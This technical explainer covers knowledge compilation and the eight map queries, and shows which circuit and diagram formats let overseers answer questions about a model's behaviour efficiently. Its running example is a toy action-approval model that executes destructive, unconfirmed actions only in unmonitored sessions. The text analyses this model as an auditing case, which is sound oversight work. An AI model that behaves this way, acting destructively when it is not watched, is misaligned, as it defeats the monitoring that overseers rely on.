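# Which formats for explaining a model's mechanisms support which oversight queries

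## What does it mean for an explanation to support a question?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. Training sets these weights, and reading them shows almost nothing about what the network will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to describe the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. Some of its researchers record their findings as lists of the concepts that a network's internal activity seems to track, and others as diagrams of the parts that produce a behaviour. A neighbouring group, with a background in logic, turns small networks into logical objects that give exactly the same outputs.

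People who oversee AI systems need to use these explanations to answer questions, but doing so is currently often difficult. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes circuit diagrams and feature lists that stay in the notebooks and scripts of the study that produced them, where nobody can combine or query them. In its example, a practitioner wants to know which filters of an image classifier encode "dog" and what would happen if someone amplified them. The statistics exist, but the practitioner has no way to query them.

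The difficulty is partly bookkeeping and partly computational. Researchers in knowledge compilation, a branch of logic-based AI, have studied the computational part for decades, asking which questions an algorithm can answer quickly when knowledge is written in a given form. In this sense, a format supports a query if a single algorithm can answer the query for anything written in that format, in time at most polynomial in the size of what is written.

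### One function, several ways to write it

Take a small model that rules on actions proposed by an AI agent. It receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether the action is authorised (A), whether it is destructive (D), whether a person has confirmed it (C), and whether the session is monitored (M). The model executes the action when

A and (not D, or C, or not M).

Four inputs give 16 combinations. The model refuses on all eight where A is false. Where A is true, its outputs are these:

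| A is true, and | M true | M false |
|---|---|---|
| D false, C false | execute | execute |
| D false, C true | execute | execute |
| D true, C false | refuse | execute |
| D true, C true | execute | execute |

It executes on 7 of the 16 inputs. That pairing of inputs with outputs is the function, and the formula above is only one way to write it. The formula lists two conditions that must both hold, A and the bracketed expression. A list of cases, any one of which is enough, computes the same function: (A and not D), or (A and C), or (A and not M). So does a neural network with two neurons. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first neuron computes h = max(0, D − C + M − 1) and the second computes max(0, A − h). The first neuron is active only when D and M are true and C is false, and it then makes the second output 0.

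A Boolean function can be written as a list of cases, any one of which makes it true, or as a list of conditions that must all hold. Logicians call these disjunctive and conjunctive normal form, and they make different questions easy to answer. With a list of cases, it is easy to tell whether the function is ever true, because any case that does not contradict itself spells out an input that works. This is harder with a list of conditions, because a choice that satisfies one condition may break another, and with hundreds of conditions the only known general methods involve some kind of search. But a list of conditions makes it easier to tell whether the function is always true, because an algorithm can check one at a time that each condition always holds, while a list of cases may cover every input only through some intricate overlap. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002)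 proves both results.

Keeping both versions, and using each for the questions it suits, can be impractical because one version may be exponentially larger than the other. A list of n conditions of the form "x₁ or y₁", "x₂ or y₂" and so on, with new variables in each, becomes a list of 2ⁿ cases, since each case has to pick one side of every condition. Twenty conditions become 1,048,576 cases.

### What counts as easy

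The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as complexity theory's accepted standard of feasibility. By the conventions it sets out, running time is measured on the worst case over all inputs of a given size, and size is the length of the input as written, so it depends on the notation. A full truth table makes almost any question easy by this standard, because an algorithm can read down the rows, but a model with 40 inputs has a table of more than a trillion rows. A polynomial-time algorithm is therefore fast only if the representation is small.

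The discussion below uses five classes of problem. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies questions about networks with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and provides an example of each class.

- P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as "does this network output yes on this input?"
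- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Can flipping at most k inputs change the output?" is one, and the flipped input is the proof.
- coNP is the mirror image, where every "no" has a short proof. "Do these three inputs fix the output, whatever the others are?" belongs here, because a single counterexample refutes it.
- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, puts a "there is" in front of a "for all": "is there a set of at most k inputs that fixes the output, whatever the others are?" Guessing the set is not enough, since checking the guess is itself a coNP problem.
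- #P contains counting problems, such as "with these inputs fixed, on how many settings of the rest does the network output yes?"

For neural networks, Barceló and colleagues proved the last four questions complete for their complexity classes, meaning that each is at least as hard as any other problem in its class. They then studied the same questions for free binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one input at a time and never test the same input twice on a path. For these diagrams, three of the four questions can be answered in polynomial time. The Σ₂ᵖ question becomes NP-complete, which is easier but still hard.

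Neural networks are hard to query efficiently because they can compute any logical formula. A single ReLU neuron, which outputs the larger of zero and its weighted sum, can compute "not x" as max(0, 1 − x) and the "and" of n inputs as max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)). Barceló and colleagues used such neurons to convert any given graph of and, or and not operations into an equivalent network in polynomial time. A fast method for answering a query about networks in general would therefore also answer it quickly for any such graph.

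All of this hardness rests on the unproven conjecture that P and NP differ. If they were equal, the first four classes would be the same. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96% in late November 2026. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions with three parts each, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm that also counts the solutions in less than exponential time. So "hard" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP or some similarly surprising equality holds, not that a problem takes exponential time.

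The parallel algorithm that OpenAI announced in the same week has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

A worst-case result can also overstate how hard a question is, because a question that is NP-complete for networks in general may be quick to answer for a particular network. Barceló and colleagues list this among the limits of their approach, and they do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability. A format may be easy for a person to read but hard for an algorithm to query, or the reverse.

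### Paying in advance

Knowledge compilation makes hard questions faster to answer by doing much of the work in advance. In an offline phase, a program called a compiler translates the original formula into a form that makes certain questions easy. This may take a very long time. In the online phase, answering each of those questions from the compiled form takes polynomial time. Suppose compiling takes ten hours, and answering a question takes one second from the compiled form but six minutes from the original. Compiling then saves time overall after about a hundred questions, and each later question saves about six minutes more.

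The number of questions matters as much as their difficulty. Darwiche and Marquis do not count a form as a compilation target just because it allows a fast check of whether a formula can be true, since compiling a formula to answer a single question is not worthwhile. They require fast answers to a whole family of questions: whether any given "or" statement follows from the formula. They also separate queries, which return information and leave the representation unchanged, from transformations, which return a new representation, such as one with an input fixed to true.

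Oversight often fits this pattern, since overseers keep asking questions about a system that stays the same for a while. *Explainability of Intelligent Transportation Systems using Knowledge Compilation* (2020) applied the method to a traffic light controller. The compilation may take a lot of computation, but it happens only once. After that, questions about the controller's behaviour can be answered with little computation by fixing some variables and counting the cases that remain.

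Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that no method can compile every formula into a form that is both small and able to answer that family of questions in polynomial time, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. Complexity theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely. Without it, some formulas can be compiled into a form that answers these questions in polynomial time only if that form is enormous.

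Darwiche and Marquis observe that the most powerful target forms are also unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. This is a drawback in an explanation, because a person may have to rely on an algorithm to read it.

### Three formats, and two kinds of circuit

A feature, in mechanistic interpretability, is a neuron or a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, ask for more than a correlation: the activation should predict the concept, and changing it should change the related behaviour. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, researchers commonly train a second network as a stand-in for part of the first. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the usual procedure. The stand-in has far more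 units than the layer it imitates, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of them silent on any one input. Software then labels each unit by summarising the texts that activate it. A feature list is the set of active units with their labels. In their example, a safety auditor sees labels about cultivating a pathogen and blocks the request. For the two-neuron model above, the list could have a single entry, h, labelled "destructive, unconfirmed and monitored". (Barceló and colleagues, like much of the wider literature on explaining models, use "feature" for an input variable, which is something else.)

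A mechanistic circuit adds connections. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's graph of computations, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges show how information flows between them. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, together let a language model learn from examples in its prompt. Some researchers look for the parts that reproduce a capability across a dataset, while others trace how the model reached its output on one input. In the small model, the part that runs from D, C and M through h to the output is a candidate mechanistic circuit for refusing authorised actions.

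A decision diagram is a graph that tests one variable at each node and ends in an output. For the small model, it could test A first and refuse if A is false, then test D and execute if D is false, then test C and execute if C is true, and finally test M, refusing if M is true and executing otherwise. These four tests cover all 16 inputs. Decision diagrams are the best-known compiled form, but others trade off size against how easy they are to query differently.

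The word "circuit" has different meanings in knowledge compilation and mechanistic interpretability. In *Knowledge compilation*, Darwiche and Marquis (2024) use it for graphs of "and" and "or" operations whose inputs are variables, their negations or constants. Such a graph is a kind of Boolean circuit, and it defines a function completely. A mechanistic circuit is only part of a larger network, together with a claim that this part is responsible for some behaviour. That claim can be wrong. Theorems about Boolean circuits therefore do not automatically apply to mechanistic circuits.

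### Three questions for an overseer

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions by the evidence they need: observing that two things go together, changing something and watching the result, or working out what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Knowledge compilation sorts questions by how much computation it takes to answer them. An overseer has to consider both, since an answer that takes little computation is no use if it rests on the wrong kind of evidence. Three questions about the small model will serve as test cases.

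The first is a consistency query, a question about whether any input meets a stated condition. For example, is there any input on which the model takes a destructive action that nobody has confirmed?

The next query is counterfactual. The model has just refused an authorised, destructive, unconfirmed action in a monitored session, and the overseer asks for the smallest change to the four inputs that would have made it execute the action. The overseer may also ask about a change inside the model, such as what the output would have been if h had been held at zero.

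The last is a worst-case query, which concerns every input in a stated set. Does the model refuse every unauthorised action, whatever the values of D, C and M? Here the set has eight members, so anyone can check them by hand. With 40 input variables instead of four, the set would have about 550 billion members.

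## How does the knowledge compilation map rank representations?

Darwiche and Marquis made their map to help people choose a form to compile into. It compares about a dozen ways of writing Boolean functions by how small the written form can be and which operations an algorithm can perform on it in polynomial time. More than twenty years later, *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) describes the map as the standard reference for classifying such representations.

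A "language" in the map is a set of formulas built by the same rules. Every language in the map can express every Boolean function, so the choice of language affects only size and ease of use.

### The parent language

All the languages are restricted versions of negation normal form, or NNF. An NNF formula is a graph with a single root and no cycles. Each leaf is true, false, or a literal (a variable or its negation). Every other node is an "and" or an "or" with any number of children. Two nodes can share a child, so a sub-formula used in ten places needs only one copy. The size of a formula is its number of edges.

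The small model's formula, A and (not D, or C, or not M), is already in NNF. Its root is an "and" node with two children, the leaf A and an "or" node with three leaves, so the formula has five edges.

NNF on its own makes none of the map's queries easy. Lists of conditions are NNF formulas too, so a fast consistency test for NNF would also work on them, and P would equal NP. The map therefore adds restrictions. Some of them keep the graph flat, with at most two edges between the root and any leaf:

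- CNF (conjunctive normal form) is the list of conditions. Each condition is a clause, an "or" of literals.
- DNF (disjunctive normal form) is the list of cases. Each case is a term, an "and" of literals.
- PI, for prime implicates, is a CNF that contains every strongest clause that follows from the formula. A clause is strongest if it no longer follows once any literal is removed.
- IP, for prime implicants, is a DNF that contains every shortest term that guarantees the formula is true.
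- MODS is a DNF that spells out every satisfying input in full. (Logicians call a satisfying input a "model", which explains the name.)

For the small model, the two clauses of the CNF happen to be all the prime implicates, and the three cases of the DNF are all the prime implicants. The model's MODS form has seven terms of four literals each.

Other restrictions allow deep graphs but limit what a node may combine. These produce the more interesting languages.

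### Decomposability

An NNF formula is decomposable if the children of every "and" node share no variables. Decomposable formulas make up the language DNNF. The small model's formula is in DNNF, since one child of its root contains only A and the other contains D, C and M.

Decomposability lets an algorithm test consistency in one pass from the leaves to the root:

1. Mark every leaf as satisfiable, except "false".
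2. Mark an "or" node as satisfiable if at least one of its children is.
3. Mark an "and" node as satisfiable if all of its children are.

The formula is consistent if the procedure marks the root as satisfiable. Step 3 relies on decomposability. In the formula (x or y) and (not x) and (not y), each of the three parts has a solution, so the procedure would mark the root as satisfiable, but no input satisfies all three at once. When the parts share no variables, their solutions cannot conflict. *Tractable Circuits in Database Theory* (2024) compares a decomposable "and" to a Cartesian product, because every solution of one part can be combined with every solution of the others.

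The same pass can answer more specific questions if the algorithm first conditions the formula by replacing some variables with fixed values. Conditioning a DNNF takes linear time and leaves it decomposable. With D true, C false and M true, the small model's formula becomes A and (false or false or false). The pass marks the root as unsatisfiable, so the model never executes a destructive, unconfirmed action in a monitored session.

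That calculation also shows that the clause "not D, or C, or not M" follows from the formula. An algorithm can check any clause this way by setting all its literals to false and testing whether anything still satisfies the formula. If nothing does, the clause follows. Any language that supports consistency and conditioning therefore supports this check.

Such a language also lets an algorithm list all the satisfying inputs. The algorithm fixes one variable at a time, tries both values, and drops a branch as soon as the consistency test fails. Every branch it keeps leads to at least one satisfying input, so with n variables and m satisfying inputs, the number of tests is at most proportional to m times n.

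Making a formula decomposable is the hard part. If two DNNF formulas share variables, joining them with an "and" gives a formula that is not decomposable. A compiler can fix this by splitting into cases on the shared variables. For example, the two halves of (x or y) and (not x or z) share x. If x is true, only z is still required, and if x is false, only y is. The formula therefore becomes (x and z) or (not x and y), which is decomposable. But k shared variables can require 2ᵏ cases, which is one way a small formula can compile into a very large one.

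### Determinism

A consistency test needs to find only one satisfying input. Counting must include every satisfying input exactly once, and decomposability does not ensure this.

The small model's DNF has the terms (A and not D), (A and C), and (A and not M). Each term fixes two of the four variables, so 4 inputs satisfy it. Adding these counts gives 12, but the model executes on only 7 inputs. The authorised, harmless, confirmed and unmonitored action satisfies all three terms, so it is counted three times. Three other inputs are counted twice.

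An NNF formula is deterministic if no input satisfies two children of the same "or" node. Formulas that are both decomposable and deterministic make up the language d-DNNF. The small model can be written in this form as

A and (not D, or (D and C), or (D and not C and not M)).

The three alternatives are now mutually exclusive. With A true, "not D" leaves C and M free and covers 4 inputs, "D and C" leaves M free and covers 2, and the last alternative covers 1. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, which is correct.

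The general counting procedure is again a single pass from the leaves. A literal counts as 1. At an "and" node, the algorithm multiplies the children's counts, which is correct because the children share no variables. At an "or" node, it adds the counts, since no input satisfies more than one child. If a child of an "or" node omits a variable that another child mentions, the algorithm first doubles that child's count for each missing variable.

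Instead of doubling, one can attach "M or not M", which is always true, wherever M is missing. Darwiche and Marquis call the resulting formulas smooth, and show that smoothing a d-DNNF takes polynomial time and increases its size at most polynomially.

Exact counting also makes it possible to test whether a formula is always true. A formula with n variables is always true if all 2ⁿ inputs satisfy it, and here only 7 of 16 do. Conditioning before counting makes the same test possible for a subset of inputs. When A is true and D is false, all four remaining inputs satisfy the formula, so these two facts guarantee execution.

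Without decomposability, determinism is of little use for answering queries. Darwiche and Marquis show that, unless P equals NP, the language of deterministic NNF formulas supports none of their eight queries.

*#CFG and #DNNF admit FPRAS* (2024) proves that, even for DNNF formulas that are not deterministic, a randomised algorithm can with high probability estimate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. This is enough for many purposes, but not for testing whether a formula is always true. A formula with 40 variables has about 1.1 trillion inputs, and an estimate accurate to one part in a million is too coarse to show whether the formula fails on one of them.

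Compilers can make a representation both deterministic and decomposable. When a compiler splits on a variable x, the cases "x is true" and "x is false" exclude each other, so the resulting "or" node is deterministic. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (2026) lists C2D and Dsharp among the state-of-the-art compilers. Such compilers usually produce decision-DNNF, a restricted form of d-DNNF in which every "or" node is a split of this kind.

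### Decision and ordering

A decision node has the form (X and α) or (not X and β), where α and β are themselves decision nodes or constants. In a diagram, it is a test of X that leads to α if X is true and to β if X is false. Formulas built entirely from decision nodes are binary decision diagrams, or BDDs.

BDDs in general are as hard to query as NNF. Any CNF can be converted to a BDD in polynomial time by drawing a small diagram for each clause and connecting the "true" exit of each diagram to the start of the next. But a path through the result may test the same variable twice and take a different exit each time, and no real input can follow such a path. Requiring decomposability rules this out, because then no path tests a variable more than once. The resulting language is FBDD, the free binary decision diagrams that Barceló and colleagues compared with neural networks.

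OBDDs, or ordered binary decision diagrams, add the requirement that every path tests the variables in the same order. The small model's decision diagram, which tests A, D, C and M in that order, is an OBDD:

```
A ── false ──> refuse
│
true
↓
D ── false ──> execute
│
true
↓
C ── true ───> execute
│
false
↓
M ── true ───> refuse
│
false
↓
execute
```

The decision diagram has four decision nodes, the minimum for this function because the output depends on all four variables. Testing D before A would take five nodes, because the diagram would then need two separate tests of A. With more variables, a bad order can make a diagram exponentially larger.

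This diagram also supports counting. If all inputs are equally likely, 1/2 of those that reach the test of M lead to execution, as do 3/4 of those that reach C, 7/8 of those that reach D, and 7/16 of all inputs. The same calculation works with unequal probabilities, as long as the variables are independent.

The map treats the set of all OBDDs and the set of OBDDs with one particular order as two languages. The difference matters only when an operation involves two diagrams. An algorithm can combine two diagrams with "and" or "or" in polynomial time if they use the same order, but if their orders differ, even testing whether some input satisfies both is NP-complete.

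### The eight queries

Darwiche and Marquis compare the languages on eight queries, which the small model can illustrate:

| Query | What it asks | Example from the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does any input satisfy the formula? | Yes |
| Validity | Does every input satisfy it? | No, only 7 of 16 do |
| Clausal entailment | Does a given clause follow from it? | "A" follows, since the model executes only authorised actions |
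| Implicant | Does a given term guarantee that it is true? | "A and not D" does, "A" alone does not |
| Equivalence | Do two formulas agree on every input? | The CNF and the DNF do |
| Sentential entailment | Does every input that satisfies one formula also satisfy another? | Every input that satisfies "A and C" leads to execution |
| Counting | How many inputs satisfy it? | 7 |
| Enumeration | Which inputs satisfy it? | The seven terms of the MODS form |

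The time limit for enumeration is polynomial in both the size of the formula and the number of satisfying inputs, because printing a long list takes a long time.

The next table shows which languages support which queries. "No" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P equals NP, and a question mark means that the answer was unknown in 2002.

| Language | Consistency | Validity | Clausal entailment | Implicant | Equivalence | Sentential entailment | Counting | Enumeration |
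|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| DNNF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| d-DNNF | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | no | yes | yes |
| FBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | ? | no | yes | yes |
| OBDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CNF | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
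| DNF | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| PI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| IP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| MODS | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

DNF has much stricter rules than DNNF but supports exactly the same queries. FBDD is also stricter than d-DNNF and supports no more queries. In both cases, the stricter language is less compact.

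People most often write constraints in CNF, but CNF supports only validity and implicant checks. It does not qualify as a compilation target because it does not support clausal entailment.

The two question marks are for testing whether two d-DNNFs, or two FBDDs, compute the same function. Darwiche and Marquis knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for either test and no proof that either is hard. They thought a fast algorithm unlikely because researchers had studied the FBDD case intensively without finding one. Randomised algorithms can do both tests in polynomial time, with a small chance of error.

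### Transformations

Conditioning is the most widely supported transformation, and every language in the map allows it in polynomial time.

Forgetting a variable removes it from a formula but keeps everything the formula implies about the other variables. To forget M, an algorithm sets M to true in one copy of the formula and to false in another, then joins the copies with an "or". For the small model, the copies are "A and (not D, or C)" and "A", so the result simplifies to "A". So for every authorised action, whatever D and C are, some value of M leads to execution. Forgetting is useful when some variables will never appear in a question.

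The remaining transformations are negation and joining formulas with "and" or "or". Darwiche and Marquis distinguish between joining two formulas and joining any number of them, because each join can multiply the sizes of its parts. Joining two diagrams of 100 nodes each may give one of 10,000, which is manageable, but twenty such joins may give one that is too large. No language in the map that is suitable as a compilation target can join any number of formulas with "and" in polynomial time. If fixed-order OBDDs could, for example, it would be easy to compile a CNF into one, because each clause has a small diagram.

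In this table, "no" is proven outright, and "no†" holds unless P equals NP.

| Language | Conditioning | Forgetting one variable | Forgetting many | Negation | "And" of two | "Or" of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNF | yes | yes | no† | yes | yes | yes |
| DNNF | yes | yes | yes | no† | no† | yes |
| d-DNNF | yes | no† | no† | ? | no† | no† |
| FBDD | yes | no† | no | yes | no† | no† |
| OBDD | yes | yes | no | yes | no† | no† |
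| OBDD, fixed order | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| CNF | yes | yes | no† | no | yes | yes |
| DNF | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PI | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| IP | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| MODS | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The transformations a representation supports can also explain which queries it supports. To check whether one formula implies another, an algorithm can negate the second, join it to the first with an "and", and test whether the result is consistent. OBDDs with a fixed order support all three steps. Negating a decision diagram only requires swapping the labels on its two final outcomes.

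A transformation is easy to overlook when choosing a language. Darwiche and Marquis give the example of planning systems built on fixed-order OBDDs. These systems depend on forgetting many variables at once, which OBDDs do not support in polynomial time, so a language such as DNNF may suit them better.

### How small each language can be

One language is at least as succinct as another if every formula in the second has an equivalent in the first that is at most polynomially larger. The definition requires only that the equivalent exists, so finding it may take a very long time.

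By this measure, Darwiche and Marquis obtain the following order, in which each language is strictly more succinct than the next:

DNNF, d-DNNF, FBDD, OBDD, OBDD with a fixed order, MODS.

"A Knowledge Compilation Map" proves the step from DNNF to d-DNNF assuming that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, and the other steps without any assumption. For most steps, one language can express a family of functions that the next cannot express compactly. For example, the function "at least one of these 20 variables is true" needs only 20 decision nodes as an OBDD, but its MODS form has 1,048,575 terms.

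The flat languages are harder to rank against decision diagrams because which is smaller depends on the function. The parity function, which is true when an odd number of variables are true, has an OBDD with 39 decision nodes for 20 variables, while a DNF for it needs 524,288 terms and a CNF needs as many clauses. But some functions with a short DNF have no small FBDD, and therefore no small OBDD.

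Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern as a trade-off between succinctness and the number of operations a representation allows. At one end, OBDDs allow many operations but take up a lot of space, while at the other, DNNFs are far more succinct but allow only a few.

No language avoids the trade-off entirely, because some formulas have no form that is both small and fast to query. This classical result, which goes back to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini, applies to every possible data structure. The argument uses a single formula that covers every 3-SAT problem of a given size. With 40 variables, there are 79,040 possible clauses with three different variables each. Each clause gets an extra variable that acts as a switch, and the formula requires every clause whose switch is on to hold. To solve a particular 3-SAT problem, a user turns on the switches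 for its clauses and asks whether the formula is still consistent, which is a clausal entailment query.

Suppose a compiler could turn this formula into a small form that allows such queries to be answered quickly. Then one stored object would be enough to solve every 3-SAT problem with 40 variables, another would be enough for 41, and so on, however long each object took to build. Complexity theorists write this possibility as NP ⊆ P/poly, and Karp and Lipton showed that it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

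For DNNF, the conclusion no longer depends on any assumption. In *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*, Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) constructed formulas from expander graphs, which are networks that have few connections per node but are hard to cut into two large pieces. Each node becomes a variable, and each connection between x and y becomes the clause "x or y". They proved that any DNNF for these formulas has a size exponential in the number of variables. In outline, every satisfying input has to pass through one of a certain set of nodes in the DNNF, and each of these nodes can handle only an exponentially small share of the inputs, so there must be exponentially many of them.

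These formulas are easy to satisfy by setting every variable to true. They are also already in prime implicate form (PI), which supports every query in the map except counting. The result therefore showed that DNNF is not at least as succinct as PI, which Darwiche and Marquis had left open. The same is true of d-DNNF, since every d-DNNF is also a DNNF. PI is not at least as succinct as DNNF either, so which is smaller depends on the function.

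Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to list the queries and transformations their application needs, then choose the most succinct language that supports all of them. If consistency and clausal entailment are enough, this usually means DNNF. If the application also needs exact counts, it means d-DNNF. An application that has to check whether one formula implies another has to use fixed-order OBDDs, PI, IP or MODS.

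This is sensible advice, but succinctness compares languages by their worst cases, and a particular function may have a small representation in all of them, as the small model does. Vinall-Smeeth (2024), in *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation*, notes that people often prefer OBDDs in practice, even though a d-DNNF can be exponentially smaller. OBDDs that use the same variable order are easy to combine. They are also canonical: once the order is fixed, each function has exactly one reduced diagram. Finding the smallest OBDD therefore means finding the best order.

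### What has changed since 2002

Researchers have since added more languages to the map. In 2002, every language on it that supported counting was deterministic and decomposable, and Darwiche and Marquis observed that determinism seemed necessary. Most languages with fast counting are still special cases of d-DNNF, according to *The Limits of Tractable Marginalization* (2025). An exception is the extended affine decision tree, which can test whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even. Under standard complexity assumptions, some functions have small such trees but no small d-DNNF.

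Another addition is the switch-list, a compressed truth table that records only where the output changes. Reading A, D, C and M as binary digits numbers the small model's inputs from 0 to 15. The output starts as "refuse" and changes at 8, 13 and 14, so the starting output and these three numbers describe the whole function. Darwiche and Marquis wrote in 2024 that switch-lists come closer than any other prominent form to matching the truth table's support for fast operations, and that they can be exponentially smaller.

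The most influential addition may be the sentential decision diagram, or SDD, which Darwiche introduced in *SDD* in 2011. While an OBDD branches on one variable at a time, an SDD can branch on whole formulas, provided that exactly one of them holds for any input. For the small model, the formulas could be "not D, or C" and "D and not C". If the first holds, the model executes when A is true. If the second holds, it executes when A is true and M is false. The count is again easy to read off. The first formula holds for three settings of D and C, each with two executing inputs, and the second holds for one setting, with one executing input, so the total is 3 × 2 + 1 = 7.

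An SDD follows a vtree instead of a variable order. A vtree is a binary tree with the variables as its leaves, and it determines how each "and" node may divide the variables between its children. In the example, the vtree puts D and C on one side and A and M on the other.

Every OBDD is also an SDD, so SDDs are at least as succinct. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that the gap can be exponential. SDDs still support most of the operations that make OBDDs useful. Darwiche showed that algorithms can combine SDDs with any Boolean operation in polynomial time. *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) confirms that they can check in polynomial time whether one SDD implies another if both follow the same vtree. *On the Relative Succinctness of Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2018) notes that SDDs and FBDDs can each express some functions compactly that the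 other cannot.

Darwiche also proved that a CNF with n variables and treewidth w has an SDD of size at most proportional to n × 2ʷ. Treewidth measures how tangled the connections between the variables are. Compiling a formula with many variables can therefore be feasible if its variables interact mostly in small groups.

A more general form, structured d-DNNF, also follows a vtree but allows any deterministic "or" node. For years it was unclear whether this freedom saved any space compared with SDDs, and whether a structured d-DNNF could always be negated in polynomial time. Vinall-Smeeth answered both questions by constructing a function that has a small structured d-DNNF but whose negation has none of polynomial size. Structured d-DNNF therefore does not support negation. It is also more succinct than SDD, because the function has no small SDD. If it had one, its negation would too, since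 SDDs support negation, and the negation's SDD would be a small structured d-DNNF. Structured d-DNNF also does not support joining two formulas with "or" or forgetting a single variable.

The proof gives a gap that grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential function, and Vinall-Smeeth leaves open whether the true gap is larger. One of the question marks from 2002, whether d-DNNF without a vtree supports negation, was also still open in 2024. For many purposes, the answer doesn't matter. For example, a d-DNNF of the inputs on which a model executes is enough to count the refusals, because they are the total minus the executions, or 16 − 7 = 9 for the small model.

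## Which operations do an overseer's questions need?

An overseer asks which actions a model will take, which inputs affect them, and what would have led to a different action, but the map's operations apply to formulas. In *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020) assume that someone has already built a Boolean circuit with the same behaviour as the model. They translate each question into a short sequence of operations on that circuit, then look up in the map which languages support those operations.

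### Writing the model as a formula

The formula has three groups of variables: the input variables, an output variable for each class the model can assign, and intermediate variables for everything it computes in between. For the small model, let E stand for "execute" and z for the bracketed expression (not D, or C, or not M). The formula requires two statements to hold:

- z is true exactly when (not D, or C, or not M) is true.
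- E is true exactly when A and z are both true.

Of the 64 possible assignments to the six variables, 16 satisfy this formula, one for each input, because the values of A, D, C and M determine z and E. In the two-neuron version of the model, z is true exactly when the first neuron, h, is zero.

Audemard and colleagues show how to do this for a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote. Each tree gets an intermediate variable for each class, which is true when the tree votes for that class. The class's output variable is true when enough trees vote for it. In their example, three trees classify fruit by whether it is sweet, green and round. Of the eight possible inputs, the forest labels one as both a grape and a banana, and gives no label to the fruit that is sweet, green and round.

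Because E is a variable in the formula, conditioning on E being true gives a formula for the actions the model executes, and conditioning on E being false gives one for the actions it refuses. This partly makes up for DNNF's lack of a validity test. If the DNNF includes E, an algorithm can set E to false and check whether anything satisfies the result. If nothing does, the model always executes. However, including E can make the DNNF larger. Conditioning yields one DNNF for the executions and another for the refusals, so the original can be small only if both of those can be small.

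### From questions to operations

To count the inputs in a class, an algorithm conditions on the class and counts the satisfying assignments. The small model's formula has 7 when E is true. The algorithm does not need to forget z first, because each input fixes z and so appears in only one assignment.

Testing whether an input variable is mandatory or forbidden for a class takes conditioning and a consistency test. A variable is mandatory if it is true for every member of the class, and forbidden if it is true for none. To test whether authorisation is mandatory for execution, the algorithm sets E to true and A to false. No assignment satisfies the resulting formula, so the model refuses every unauthorised action, whatever the values of D, C and M. This answers the overseer's worst-case query with a single consistency test, and a model with 40 input variables would still need only one, on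 a larger formula.

The same method works for combinations of variables, so we can also use it to answer the overseer's first question, whether the model can execute a destructive action that nobody has confirmed. The formula stays consistent when E and D are set to true and C to false, so the answer is yes. Enumeration finds exactly one such input, an authorised action in an unmonitored session.

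An overseer might then ask whether monitoring (M) matters. An input variable is irrelevant to a class if changing it never moves an input into or out of the class. To test this, an algorithm sets E to true and forgets the intermediate variables, which leaves a formula over the inputs alone. It then fixes M to true in one copy of the formula and to false in another, and checks whether the copies are equivalent. The first copy is "A and (not D, or C)" and the second is "A". They differ when A and D are true and C is false, so monitoring matters.

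Counting satisfying inputs could also have revealed this difference, since the first copy has three and the second has four. But equal counts would not have proved that the copies behave the same. For example, if a model outputs "yes" when exactly one of two variables is true, fixing the first variable as true or as false leaves one satisfying input either way, but the second variable is false in the first case and true in the second.

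An overseer may also want to know the direction of an effect. A class is monotone in a variable if switching the variable on never removes an input from the class, and anti-monotone if switching it off never does. The procedure is the same as for irrelevance, except that the last step tests whether one formula implies another. Execution is monotone in C and anti-monotone in M, so neither confirming an action nor switching monitoring off ever causes a refusal.

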